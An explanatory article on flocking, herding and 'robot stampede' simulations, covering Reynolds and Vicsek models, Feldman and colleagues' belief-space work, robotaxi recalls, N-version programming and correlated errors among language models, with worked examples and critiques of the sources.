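# Robot stampedes and adversarial herding in simulated groups of agents

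## Flocking, herding and following: the basic ideas

Collective motion is the coordinated movement of many individuals that respond to one another. Flocks of birds, schools of fish, cars on a motorway and swarms of robots all show it, usually with no member in charge. Researchers study it largely through computer simulations, which also show how such groups fail. A group can run off in one direction because its members keep reinforcing each other, or someone who understands how the members respond can steer it somewhere it would not otherwise go. Feldman, Dant and Lutters (2018), in *Simon's Anthill*, simulated groups that move through a space of opinions instead of a physical one. The terms "robot stampede" and "adversarial herding" come from their work on that model.

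Several research communities study this subject for different reasons. Swarm roboticists want to move a large number of machines while controlling only a few. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (di Bernardo, 2026) reviews recent work on this problem by di Bernardo and collaborators, and lists traffic management and synthetic biology among other applications. Crowd-safety researchers want to know how people move through doors and streets, and why some gatherings turn deadly. Researchers who study online manipulation ask whether a handful of accounts can shift a whole population's opinions. Most recently, researchers in multi-agent AI have begun to ask whether programs run by large language models copy and mislead one another in the same ways.

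### Agents, rules and time steps

Nearly all the evidence comes from agent-based simulation. An agent is a unit (a robot, a program, or a model of an animal or a person) that chooses its own next move from what it senses. The programmer writes rules for how a single agent chooses its move, but none for what the group should do, and then puts some number of agents into a space. At each time step, every agent checks its surroundings, applies the rules and moves a little, and this repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

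Groups often behave in ways that are hard to guess from the rules their members follow. In *Agent-Based Modeling*, Bonabeau (2002) describes a game for 10 to 40 people in a room. Each person chooses two others at random, A and B, and walks so as to keep A between themselves and B. People mill about aimlessly. If each person must instead stand between A and B, the whole room collapses into a tight knot almost at once. The two instructions differ very little, and neither mentions milling or clustering.

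Patterns of this kind are emergent phenomena, which *Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics* (Adrian, Amos and colleagues, 2025) defines as properties of a system that arise only through the interaction of its parts. Observers cannot easily predict them by watching individuals in isolation, according to the glossary. In Bonabeau's example, a traffic jam can travel backwards while every car in it drives forwards. Robot builders can therefore test one machine thoroughly and still know little about what five hundred of them will do together.

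Reproducing a pattern in an agent-based simulation shows only that certain rules are enough to produce it. Other rules might produce the same pattern, and the real birds or people might use those. This weakness affects almost everything else in the subject. It is also a problem for the economists' hope, quoted by Bonabeau, that "Can you explain it?" will one day mean "Can you grow it?", so that reproducing a pattern would count as explaining it. Bonabeau says plainly that agent-based models are easy to program and that this ease often leads to improper use.

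### Reynolds's flock

The standard model of flocking came out of computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to put a flock of birds on the screen without drawing a path for each bird, so he gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules about its nearby flockmates. Later writers have renamed all three, and the newer names come first here:

1. Separation (Reynolds called it collision avoidance): steer away from flockmates that are too close.
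2. Alignment (velocity matching): match the heading and speed of nearby flockmates.
3. Cohesion (flock centering): move towards the centre of the nearby flockmates.

Heading means the direction in which an agent is moving. The rules are listed in order of priority. Reynolds's first version simply averaged the accelerations from the three rules, which worked tolerably in open air but badly near obstacles. If one rule produces a hard left turn and another a hard right, the average is nearly zero, and the boid flies straight into the wall. So he set a fixed amount of acceleration for each boid at each moment and allocated it by priority, giving the most urgent rule as much as it required and dividing whatever remained among the others.

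Cohesion mainly affects boids at the edge of a flock. A boid deep inside has neighbours on every side, so their centre is roughly where it already is, and the rule barely moves it. A boid at the edge has neighbours on only one side, so the rule pulls it inward. Because each boid responds only to nearby flockmates, a flock can split around a tree and continue as two flocks.

Limiting the rules to nearby flockmates mattered more than Reynolds had expected. An earlier version of the program drew every boid towards the centre of the entire flock, so a widely scattered flock rushed inward all at once, which looked nothing like birds. He concluded that what people recognise as flocking "depends upon a limited, localized view of the world". In the later version, a flockmate's influence falls off with the square of its distance. Reynolds did not have strong evidence that real birds follow his rules.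 He cites measurements of schooling fish that fit the fall-off with distance, but he concedes that the simulation's success is hard to measure objectively, and relies on the fact that viewers immediately recognised a flock.

### One alignment step, worked through

Alignment alone can make a crowd of agents move in the same direction. In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues dropped separation and cohesion from their model in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. Their agents are points that move at the same constant speed. At each time step, an agent takes the average heading of every agent within a fixed radius, including itself, and adds a small random error.

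Averaging headings requires some care, because angles wrap around at 360 degrees. Take three agents:

| Agent | Heading | Sine | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10° | 0.174 | 0.985 |
| B | 50° | 0.766 | 0.643 |
| C | 350° | −0.174 | 0.985 |
| Mean | | 0.255 | 0.871 |

Suppose three agents have headings of 10°, 50° and 350°, so all three are moving roughly towards 0°. The ordinary average of these numbers is about 137°, which points partly backwards. Vicsek and colleagues avoid this by treating each heading as an arrow of length one and averaging the arrows. The new heading is the angle whose tangent is the mean sine divided by the mean cosine. Here that is 0.255 / 0.871 = 0.293, which gives 16.3°. If each agent is within range of the other two and we ignore the random error, all three turn to 16.3° in a single step.

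Suppose instead that A is in the middle, within range of both the others, while B and C are too far apart to affect each other. A still turns to 16.3°. B and C each average their own heading with A's, so B turns to 30° and C to 0°. The gap between B and C has shrunk from 60 degrees to 30, and if the same agents stay in range it will halve again at each step. The group still converges, but slowly, and in the meantime B and C are looking at different parts of the world. A wider radius makes the agents agree faster but reduces the variety in what they see.

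The length of the average arrow measures order. It is close to 0 when headings are random and exactly 1 when they are all the same; for the three agents above it starts at 0.91. Vicsek and colleagues tracked this number as they varied the crowding and the random error. In one run they put 300 agents in a square 25 interaction radii on a side, with errors of up to about 3 degrees either way. If the agents were spread evenly, each would have one or two others in range. They formed separate groups that moved off in different directions. When the square was only 5 radii on a side, with the same errors, each agent would have nearly forty others in range if evenly spread, and all the agents ended up moving in the same direction.

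No agent chose the direction in which the group ended up moving. The rule favours no heading over any other, and the starting headings were random, so small accidents early in the run determined where everyone went. This is a very pure case of agents following their neighbours, because they had no goal and sensed only each other. A real robot also has a camera and a destination, and the difference between a flock and a stampede depends on whether those are strong enough to compete with the neighbours' influence.

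### Two meanings of herding

"Herding" has nearly opposite meanings in two literatures. In robotics, it means directing the movement of others, as a sheepdog does. *Multi-Robot Cooperative Herding through Backstepping Control Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, describes herders that steer "evaders", usually by repelling them. In economics and psychology, herding means that each individual goes along with the majority. *Fair Transmission of Individual Signals and Formation of Mainstream Information* gives seasonal fashions, investment booms, rumours and escapes from danger as common examples, and Bonabeau uses the word in this sense when he discusses crowds at a fire exit.

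From here on, "herding" means only the first of these, steering a group from outside or inside. The agent that steers is the herder, and the agents it steers are its targets. "Following" means copying the choices or movements of others.

Herding and following can each happen without the other. Vicsek's agents follow one another without a herder. Pierson and Schwager's *Bio-Inspired Non-Cooperative Multi-Robot Herding* begins with simulated sheep that move away from robot dogs but do not respond to other sheep, and the dogs can still drive a sheep to a chosen spot. The combination deserves the most attention because a herder may need to move only a few agents if the others follow them.

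The word "stampede" also implies panic. Bonabeau (2002) assumed that panic sets off crowd stampedes and that frightened people stop thinking for themselves. Adrian and colleagues, whose glossary has 65 contributors from several disciplines, reject most of that picture. They write that in the large majority of disasters that newspapers call stampedes, people died in crushes, where the crowd became so dense that they could not control their own movements or, eventually, breathe. Researchers studying evacuations repeatedly find strangers helping each other. For simulated agents, "stampede" should therefore not imply fear. A stampede is a self-reinforcing mass movement in which agents respond more to one another than to what they sense of their environment. Flocking is looser. Agents align with their neighbours, but the group can still change direction.

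### Willing, indifferent and hostile targets

How hard a group is to herd depends a good deal on how far its members cooperate or resist. Pierson and Schwager describe a scale. At one end is the fully cooperative case, in which every robot works towards the same goal. Reynolds's boids belong here, because he moved a flock across the screen by giving every boid the same target point and moving that point ahead of them. At the other end is the fully adversarial case, in which two teams work towards opposite goals. Sheepdog work sits in the middle, because the sheep are "not actively inclined nor opposed to being steered" and just move away from the dogs.

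That kind of indifference makes herding easier. If a sheep always retreats from a dog, and retreats faster the closer the dog comes, an engineer can write its response as an equation and exploit it, as Pierson and Schwager do. The herder needs a reliable model of how the sheep react, but it doesn't need to communicate with them or have their consent.

A hostile target cannot be relied on to react as its herders expect, because it may work out what they expect and do something else. *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a swarm trying to reach a protected area, where the herders must put guarding the area ahead of chasing the intruders. It argues that earlier methods, including some that close off every path of intrusion, still depend on assumptions that often fail against an adversary.

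In adversarial herding, the herder is the hostile party. It steers a group against the group's own interests or those of its owner, usually without the group knowing. This differs from what roboticists mean when they call a herding problem adversarial, which is that the targets are fighting the herder. The targets of adversarial herding may well sit in the middle of this scale, reacting predictably and without resisting, since a target that does not know about the herder has no reason to change how it reacts.

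### From positions in a room to positions on a question

The alignment step still works if the agents' coordinates stand for opinions instead of physical positions. Two agents are then close together if they hold similar views, and an agent's heading is the direction in which its views are changing. Sines and cosines are convenient for averaging headings on a flat surface. With more dimensions, the modeller averages arrows with more components, and the procedure is otherwise the same. Feldman and colleagues modelled opinions this way by extending Reynolds's model to any number of dimensions.

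The arithmetic still works, but that is not evidence that people behave this way. Feldman and colleagues call movement through beliefs "analogous" to animal motion through physical space, and the analogy contains several claims, any of which could be false while the others were true. One is that the distance between two opinions is a meaningful quantity. Another is that opinions have something like momentum, so that a person whose views have been drifting one way will tend to keep drifting that way. A third is that people influence each other less as their views grow further apart.

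The shared mathematics also hides differences. Reynolds put collision avoidance first because bodies take up room, but any number of people can hold exactly the same opinion. Feldman and colleagues list dimension, velocity, heading and influence as the adjustable elements of their model, and none of these keeps agents apart.

*Simon's Anthill* offers some support for the analogy. It cites brain scans in which the activity of storytellers and listeners aligned when they understood each other, and it points to political alignment and cycles in fashion. These examples make it plausible that people align, but they do not measure how influence changes with distance in a space of beliefs, as the fish studies that Reynolds cites did for distance in water. Researchers who work with language-model agents can study this more easily, because they can run the agents and observe them directly. Evidence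 about human opinion has to come from people, and Feldman and colleagues named a test against records of online conversation as their next goal.

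## How copying neighbours turns a flock into a stampede

Vicsek's agents split into separate groups when each had one or two others in range, and moved as a single mass when each had nearly forty. *This One Simple Trick Disrupts Digital Communities* (Feldman, Dant and Lutters, 2018) describes a model of opinion that depends on range in much the same way. Other agents affect an agent's heading if they are within a radius called the social influence horizon, r. The paper reports that changing r alone takes a population from independent wandering through flocking to a stampede.

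### Opinions as a moving point

Feldman and colleagues use "belief space" to mean the part of all information that people hold opinions about. In the simulator, each axis of this space represents one statement, and an agent's position on the axis is its view of that statement. An agent with views on two statements is a point in a square, and one with views on ten, the most the simulator allows, is a point in a ten-dimensional cube. All axes are independent and count equally. The researchers admit this is naive, but they think the approach would extend to less regular spaces.

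Each agent also has a speed and a heading. At every time step it does three things:

1. It moves. Its new position is its old position plus heading × speed × elapsed time.
2. It works out a target heading by averaging the headings of all other agents within r. A neighbour's weight is 1 − distance/r, so influence falls in a straight line from 1 for an agent at the same spot to 0 for an agent at the horizon.
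3. It turns part of the way. The angle it turns through is the angle to the target × turning rate × elapsed time.

These agents turn gradually toward the average heading of their neighbours, whereas Vicsek's adopted it at once, apart from a small error. If the turning rate multiplied by the elapsed time is 0.1, an agent 90° off its target turns 9° in the first step and 8.1° in the second, and needs seven steps to get halfway. Since an agent leaves itself out of the average, its past heading affects its new one only through this lag. The turn works in any number of dimensions because the current and target headings always lie in a plane, and the agent can rotate within it.

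### Two neighbours, worked through

Suppose an agent has one neighbour at distance 1 heading at 0° and another at distance 3 heading at 90°. When r is 4, their weights are 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The average arrow has components of 0.75 along 0° and 0.25 along 90°, which gives a target heading of 18.4°.

If r shrinks to 1.5, the far neighbour drops out. The near neighbour's weight falls to 0.33, but it is the only neighbour left, so the target is 0°. If r grows to 20, the weights become 0.95 and 0.85 and the target is 41.8°, close to the midpoint. So a longer horizon brings in agents from further away and makes distance matter less among the agents already in range.

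The printed formula for this step must be wrong. A weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, which in the first case is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The printed formula divides by one minus the sum of the distances, which is 1 − (1 + 3) = −3. Dividing by a negative number reverses the direction, so the agent would aim for 198.4°, exactly opposite to the correct heading. With the horizon at 1.5, the divisor is 1 − 1 = 0 and the formula is undefined. Feldman and colleagues describe the step in words as an average with a linear fall-off, and the agents in their runs did align, so the mistake is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the program.

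Another gap, which is harder to repair, is that the printed equations align agents' headings but don't pull agents together. Agents with the same heading would stay as spread out as before, yet the stampeding agents in the published pictures form a tight cluster. Collision avoidance is the only part of Reynolds's model that the paper mentions removing, so the simulator probably kept his cohesion rule, with r setting its range as well. If so, the stampede comes both from agents copying headings and from agents moving towards one another, and anyone rebuilding the model from the paper would have to guess how much each contributes.

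### Three phases from one setting

A typical experiment had 100 agents and ten runs for each set of conditions. The agents started at random places within 5 units of the centre on every axis, and a barrier at 10 units reflected any that reached it. Feldman and colleagues justify the barrier by pointing out that many concepts have natural limits, such as how long or short a skirt can be. They ran most of the simulations in two dimensions, where the pictures are easy to read.

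| r | Phase | What the agents did | Path difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nomadic | Kept their starting headings until they met the barrier | 30,000–42,000 |
| 0.1 to 1.6 | Flocking | Aligned with neighbours and circled the centre, with the groups' headings changing over time | 7,000–28,000 |
| 3.2 and above | Stampede | Bunched together, aligned almost completely and ran for the barrier | 0–5,000 |

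The last column measures how much an agent's path differed from those of the other agents, using a method explained below. In the stampede phase, the agents first drew together in an elliptical spiral. Once the cluster was compact, it moved steadily towards the edge of the space until the barrier stopped it.

The difference is partly explained by how many neighbours each agent has at the start. With 100 agents scattered at random over a square 10 units on a side, an agent has on average about 7 others in range when r is 1.6, and about 24 when r is 3.2. With 7, agents in different parts of the square respond to different neighbours, so local groups form with different headings and change each other's headings whenever they meet. With 24, the sets of neighbours overlap heavily, and when r covers the whole space, every agent averages over nearly the same set of agents.

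That average is a very weak signal at first. A hundred random headings nearly cancel out, leaving an average arrow about a tenth as long as it would be if all the headings matched. But an agent uses only the arrow's direction, so it turns just as quickly as it would if the arrow were at full length. All the agents turn towards roughly the same chance direction, which makes the arrow longer. Once their headings match, the average is the same as each agent's own heading, and the alignment rule no longer makes any of them turn. *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (Feldman, Dant and Lutters, 2018) compares this to a dry noodle, which is stiff enough to move as one piece, whereas one end of a cooked noodle can move without the other.

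A stampede is supposed to involve agents responding more to each other than to their surroundings, but these agents have almost no surroundings to respond to. The equations include no food, danger or destination, and an agent detects the barrier only by bouncing off it, so the agents in the cluster have no warning to ignore. The runs therefore show that mutual influence is enough to produce a runaway group, but not how strong a contrary signal would have to be to stop one.

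### Measuring whether two paths are alike

The three phases are easy to see on a screen, but Feldman and colleagues wanted a program to recognise them. They used dynamic time warping, which compares two sequences that may run at different speeds. It stretches or compresses the time axis of each sequence until the two match as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences.

Suppose one agent's positions along an axis are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and another's are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The second agent follows the same path one step later. Comparing their positions at each moment gives differences of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 3. Dynamic time warping can match the first agent's single 0 with both of the second agent's 0s, then 1 with 1, 2 with 2, and both of the first agent's 3s with the second agent's single 3. The total is then 0, so an agent that trails another along the same track counts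 as having taken the same path, as it should in a measure of following.

Each agent's total is the sum of its warping distances to all the others. With 100 agents, a total of 30,000 is about 300 per pair, and the stampede's maximum of 5,000 is about 50. These figures have no meaning outside this simulator, since they grow with the length of the run and the size of the space. But the three ranges do not overlap, and Feldman and colleagues take this as strong support for three distinct phases that a program can tell apart statistically.

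A program could certainly sort these runs by their totals, but the evidence that the phases are distinct is weaker. The reported values of r (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.6, 3.2) look like a series that doubles each time, and a quantity that changed smoothly would also leave gaps if sampled so sparsely. The gaps between the totals here are only about 2,000 wide, while the flocking range alone spans 21,000. Flocking at r = 0.1, where an agent starts with about a 3% chance of having anybody in range, may well resemble wandering more than it resembles flocking at r = 1.6. The group starts to run away somewhere between r = 1.6 and r = 3.2, but we can't tell from these results whether that happens suddenly.

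We also can't tell from a low total where the group is going, because dynamic time warping measures only agreement among the agents, not whether they are running away. A hundred agents circling the centre in a tight pack would get a similar score to a hundred agents racing for the barrier. Something close to this happened in the paper's experiment with nomads, agents that ignore the others and keep their own course. When nomads made up 10% of the population, the rest stayed tightly clustered but rarely reached the barrier.

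### Maps drawn from paths

The harm a stampede does is clearer in what Feldman and colleagues call belief maps. In *Simon's Anthill*, they divided the space into labelled cells and had each agent record the label of every cell it crossed. They then discarded the coordinates and tried to rebuild the space from these lists. Each cell became a node in a network, and each agent's path became a string of linked nodes. Where two agents had crossed the same cell, their strings joined. A standard layout program, which treats the links roughly as springs, then arranged the network on a page.

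The nomads' paths reproduced the rectangular outline of the space. The flocking agents' map was detailed in the popular middle and unreliable at the edges, where few of them went. The stampeding agents' map bore no relation to the original coordinates. The authors conclude that this group combined one agent's knowledge of the environment with "the social inertia of a population". A hundred agents that all follow the same path bring back about as much information as one, and someone reading their reports might mistake the repetition for confirmation.

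The maps were meant to show readers whether an opinion lay in well-explored territory or on a narrow track that a crowd was running along, if the method worked on human conversation.

### Do more dimensions protect a group?

Feldman and colleagues report that stampedes start more easily in spaces with fewer dimensions. They connect this with a finding by the social psychologists Moscovici and Doise that groups in free discussion first reduce a complicated question to a simple one and then polarise around it. Groups compromise more often when rules of procedure hinder this simplifying. It therefore seems that designers of discussion forums can protect people from stampeding by keeping many issues under discussion.

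The simulations support this only if r is multiplied by the square root of the number of dimensions. With that change, the agents behaved as before. The paper calls this an example of the "curse of dimensionality", and Pythagoras's theorem is enough to explain it. Each extra axis adds another squared difference to the distance between two agents, so typical distances grow with the square root of the number of axes. Two agents placed at random in the starting region are typically about 5.8 units apart in two dimensions and 12.9 in ten. A horizon of 3.2 is enough for a stampede in two dimensions, but in ten it would probably not include any pair of agents at the start. By the scaling rule, multiplying the horizon by √5, to about 7.2, would bring the stampede back.

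So extra dimensions protect a group only if r stays fixed, which depends on how agents choose whom to respond to. The Association for Psychological Science, in a cover story on crowds, reports that people walking in a crowd coordinate with others within a few metres, while starlings respond to their seven nearest neighbours, however far away those are. If agents behave like starlings, each one still responds to seven neighbours after the population spreads out. A social network that shows every user the most similar accounts it can find works in much the same way. Adding issues would make those accounts less similar to the user, but the user would still see just as many of them.

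The claim seems more plausible if a discussion narrows while people's tolerance for distance stays the same. Suppose two people are 2 units apart on each of ten statements, which puts them 6.3 units apart overall. If people influence each other only within a horizon of 3.2 units, neither affects the other. If the argument narrows to two of those statements, the distance drops to 2.8 and they begin to influence each other, though neither has changed their mind about anything. *Belief places and spaces* (Feldman, Dant and Lutters, 2019) makes a similar point, that fewer dimensions in effect move individuals closer together. This is a plausible account of how a complicated dispute could turn into two groups that each move in step, but it assumes that people have a fixed horizon.

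### Is a tight cluster an echo chamber?

The main objection to the model is that it shows points aligning within a square, and only an analogy connects this to echo chambers. The same objection applies to much research on opinion dynamics. *Simulation of consensus, divergence, and polarization* discusses the criticism that applying physical models to social systems often requires unprincipled assumptions about what a belief is and how people affect each other. Modellers sometimes adopt these assumptions merely because they produce an end state that looks reasonable. Feldman and colleagues found alignment using Reynolds's model, which they had chosen partly because it captures alignment.

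The analogy also conflicts with the usual account of echo chambers, in which members hear only from people who already think like them. In the model, agents that respond only to others with similar views have a short horizon, and they flock. Agents stampede when each one responds to all the others, including those that started furthest away. Taken literally, the analogy would mean that filter bubbles prevent runaway opinion and that universal exposure causes it.

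A better reading is that the simulated population is a group that has already closed itself off, and r describes how densely its members are connected. *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* supports this reading, since Feldman and colleagues locate the danger in a closed, well-connected network of similar individuals. But the model then doesn't explain how the group became closed, which is a large part of what people want to know about echo chambers.

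The researchers answered the objection by looking for the same patterns in things people write. They began with players of Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which a referee, the dungeon master, describes an imaginary place and the players decide as a group what to do there. The game suited this work because many groups can go through the same place and the researchers know its true layout. *Dungeons for Science* (Dant, Feldman and Lutters, 2019) describes a dungeon of four rooms in a fixed order, joined by gates that closed behind the players. Groups of four met goblins, a trapped room, a troll too strong to fight safely, and a dragon that demanded they leave either an old woman or a boy to starve. Five groups finished and one stopped partway. The 23 participants wrote 9,709 posts in total, at first on a bulletin board and later in the chat program Slack.

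The analysis was simple word counting. Feldman and colleagues lined up the transcripts using the introductions that every dungeon master pasted at the start of each room. Words common to all the groups became the room's label, such as "rope-gate-orb", and words particular to one group showed how that group had approached the problem. Two groups could disagree on up to five of the twelve label words, but with all five groups included, the labels varied by at most two. Eleven of the fourteen players who answered a survey about the finished map recognised their own experiences in it.

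This is decent evidence that people's paths through an imaginary place can yield a usable map of it, but it doesn't test the three phases. The study did not vary or estimate a horizon for the players, and it did not report sorting them into nomads, flocks and stampedes. The dungeon could hardly have produced such a result anyway, since every group had to take the only route through it.

One finding even counts against the method. All five groups that reached the dragon refused its choice and offered one of their own members instead. The researchers had strongly encouraged players not to discuss the dungeon with future players, so the groups probably arrived at this separately, helped by wording that hinted at the option. A program that compared their transcripts would still find five closely aligned paths. In the simulator, alignment is evidence of influence because the agents have nothing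 in common except the barrier, but people also share circumstances that can produce the same alignment without any copying.

*Stampede Theory* (Feldman, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, extends the approach to text that people produce online. Feldman treats people as having high social influence when they use similar terms at the same time, and as nomads when their words fit poorly with everyone else's, with flocking in between. The abstract states that each behaviour has an identifiable signature that comparing trajectories can reveal. On a map made from such text, nomads mark out the boundaries, flocks appear as popular regions with blurred edges, and stampedes form narrow ridges. Feldman proposes using these patterns to judge whether information is trustworthy without checking the information itself.

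That would be very useful if it worked, since behaviour is much easier to monitor than truth. But people can use similar words at the same time because they are reacting to the same event, as well as because they are influencing each other. During an eclipse, thousands of strangers post nearly the same sentence within minutes because they are all looking at the sky. A method that used only timing and vocabulary would class them with a crowd repeating a rumour. To separate the two, a researcher would have to change who can see whose posts, much as the simulations changed r, and check whether the paths diverge.

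## The robot stampede: identical machines making the same mistake

Machines with the same software can agree without copying one another, like the strangers posting about an eclipse. The story that gave the "robot stampede" its name is an example. It opens *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes*, by Feldman and colleagues, and is set in Los Angeles in the summer of 2024, then several years away. Self-driving cars fill the freeways, and their routing works so well that passengers rarely look up.

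A wildfire driven by gales reaches the 405 freeway near Bel-Air, and police close the road. The routing software redirects cars through neighbourhoods that are already burning, because the satellite map updates do not show the fire there yet. Nobody has trained the cars to recognise sheets of flame across a road, so their sensors register the way as clear. Thousands of them converge on a two-lane road along a ridge, drive into the fire and swerve into a ravine, three or four every second. The software looks for another route only when the pile of wrecks is big enough to register as an obstruction. Engineers then take weeks to work out what happened and patch the millions of identical cars.

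The rate is too high. Three or four cars a second is 10,800 to 14,400 an hour, which is freeway traffic, and human drivers manage roughly 2,000 an hour in a lane. But the argument doesn't depend on the rate. It runs as follows:

1. The cars in a fleet run the same software.
2. The same situation therefore produces the same error in all of them.
3. The network notices the error only after many cars have made it.
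4. A car with a different design would behave differently and break the chain.
5. The law should therefore require a minimum number of independent systems in large applications such as transport.

### Nobody in the story copies anybody

A single car on the ridge road would still drive into the fire, because it would have the same map and sensors and take the same route. A single agent in the Feldman simulations would keep its starting heading, because a stampede there needs other agents to align with. The cars are an example of shared-cause failure, in which many agents fail together because they have the same design or data, without copying one another.

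The cars affect each other through traffic, but this makes them less likely to follow one another, because routing software sends cars away from crowded roads. It sends them to the ridge road partly because that road is empty.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. To stop a stampede, a designer can weaken the links between agents or add agents that do not follow the others. If someone cut the radio links on the ridge road, each car would still compute the same route, and the cars behind would get no warning of the wrecks ahead. The cars need faster communication, a better map or a sensor that recognises fire. A better map would do little for a simulated crowd whose agents are responding mainly to one another. Feldman and colleagues treat similarity and dense connection as contributing to the same danger, but similarity alone is enough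 to cause the failure in their story.

### How well real fleets fit the story

The claim that machines sharing software also share errors is well supported. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which the robotaxi company filed with the US road safety regulator, describes something close to a controlled test. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. The report covers 444 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect.

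A later recall is closer to the closed freeway in the story. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

The Phoenix collisions also support the claim that the network learns too late, since the first collision did not prevent the second. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January. But identical software also helped, because one correction reached all 444 cars in about three weeks, whereas a human driver who learns to watch for crooked tow loads does not pass that lesson on to hundreds of others.

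Corrections do not always work, though. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo told the Austin school district it had fixed a fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses, but the district listed at least five more violations afterwards. Corrections also do not prepare a fleet for new problems. Feldman and colleagues predicted that their patched cars would be just as vulnerable to the next unforeseen problem, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep meeting situations they have no script for.

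### The car that saves lives by breaking down

Feldman and colleagues then repeat the fire scenario with a mixture of vehicles. This time, a cheap car of another make stops in the middle of the ridge road when its electronics short out and its motor seizes. The model is notorious for failures and has been known to hit pedestrians. But because it blocks the road early, the routing software sends everyone else away from the fire, and hundreds of people survive.

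This is weak support for variety itself. The breakdown saves people because it blocks the road, and a standard car with a flat battery would have blocked it equally well. The breakdown also has to happen in the right place, since a mile further back it might trap people who could otherwise have escaped. And a population that includes this model also has to deal with its failures on all the days when there is no fire.

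A better example would be a car with a difference relevant to the danger, such as a heat sensor. It would stop when it detected the fire, and it could warn the others. The warning would help only if the other cars received it and acted on it, so the fleet would need good communication between cars as well as variety. A car that differed in some other way, but relied on the same out-of-date map and had no better sensors, would follow the same road into the fire.

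### Do separate designs fail separately?

Software engineers have studied a version of this question with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

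*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

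On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many. One program from Virginia failed 71 times in the million tests, and two programs from California failed on all 71 of those inputs. A majority vote among the three would have done no better than the Virginia program alone.

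The common faults all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university did not explain them. The programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case.

Variety can keep a fleet from failing completely even when the programs' failures are far from independent. The experiment's results look much better for a fleet than for anyone counting on one-in-a-million odds, though they are usually presented as bad news for variety. By a count from the published tables, at least one program failed on 16,461 of the inputs, but on 15,206 of those only one did, and no more than eight ever failed at once. If each program had driven an equal share of a fleet, the worst input in a million would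 have stopped 30% of the cars. A fleet running any single program would have stopped completely whenever that program failed.

But all 27 programs came from one specification, which the researchers had carefully debugged beforehand. A mistake in it could have affected every program, just as a fire missing from a shared map would affect every make of car.

Language models have brought the question back. They make extra versions of a program cheap to write, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, but different models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions and 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at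 random. On another, with 12,032 questions and 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which shows the effects of the overlap more clearly. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms chose their models at random, about 20% got none. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 0.3%. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates, so not all of the overlap is error. Here too, using separately designed models helped a good deal, though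 much less than independent rankings would have.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. When k forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. For these three models that comes to 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, so mixing them seems to add little variety. Some of the correlation probably comes from the questions, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

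### The forecast and the record

A milder version of the story had already happened in Los Angeles when Feldman and colleagues wrote it. In December 2017 a wildfire closed part of the 405 near Bel-Air, and police asked drivers to stop using navigation apps, which were sending them down open streets in burning neighbourhoods. This was a shared-cause failure, because the apps treated a lack of traffic as a sign of a good road and so gave many drivers the same bad advice. Unlike the cars in the story, the drivers could see smoke and turn round.

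The flash crash of 6 May 2010, which Feldman and colleagues cite as an example of a machine stampede, fits the term much better. US regulators traced it to an automated program selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures for an investment fund. The program based its selling speed on trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. A trader later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing fake orders that day, though how much they contributed to the crash is disputed.

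The market fits the definition of a stampede, although the trading programs did not strictly copy each other's decisions. Each responded to prices and volumes that the others were producing, while the value of the underlying companies had hardly changed. Separate firms had written separate programs, so the market would have satisfied a rule requiring several independent systems. A five-second halt in futures trading stopped the fall by interrupting the programs' influence on each other. The same kind of interruption would not have helped the cars on the ridge.

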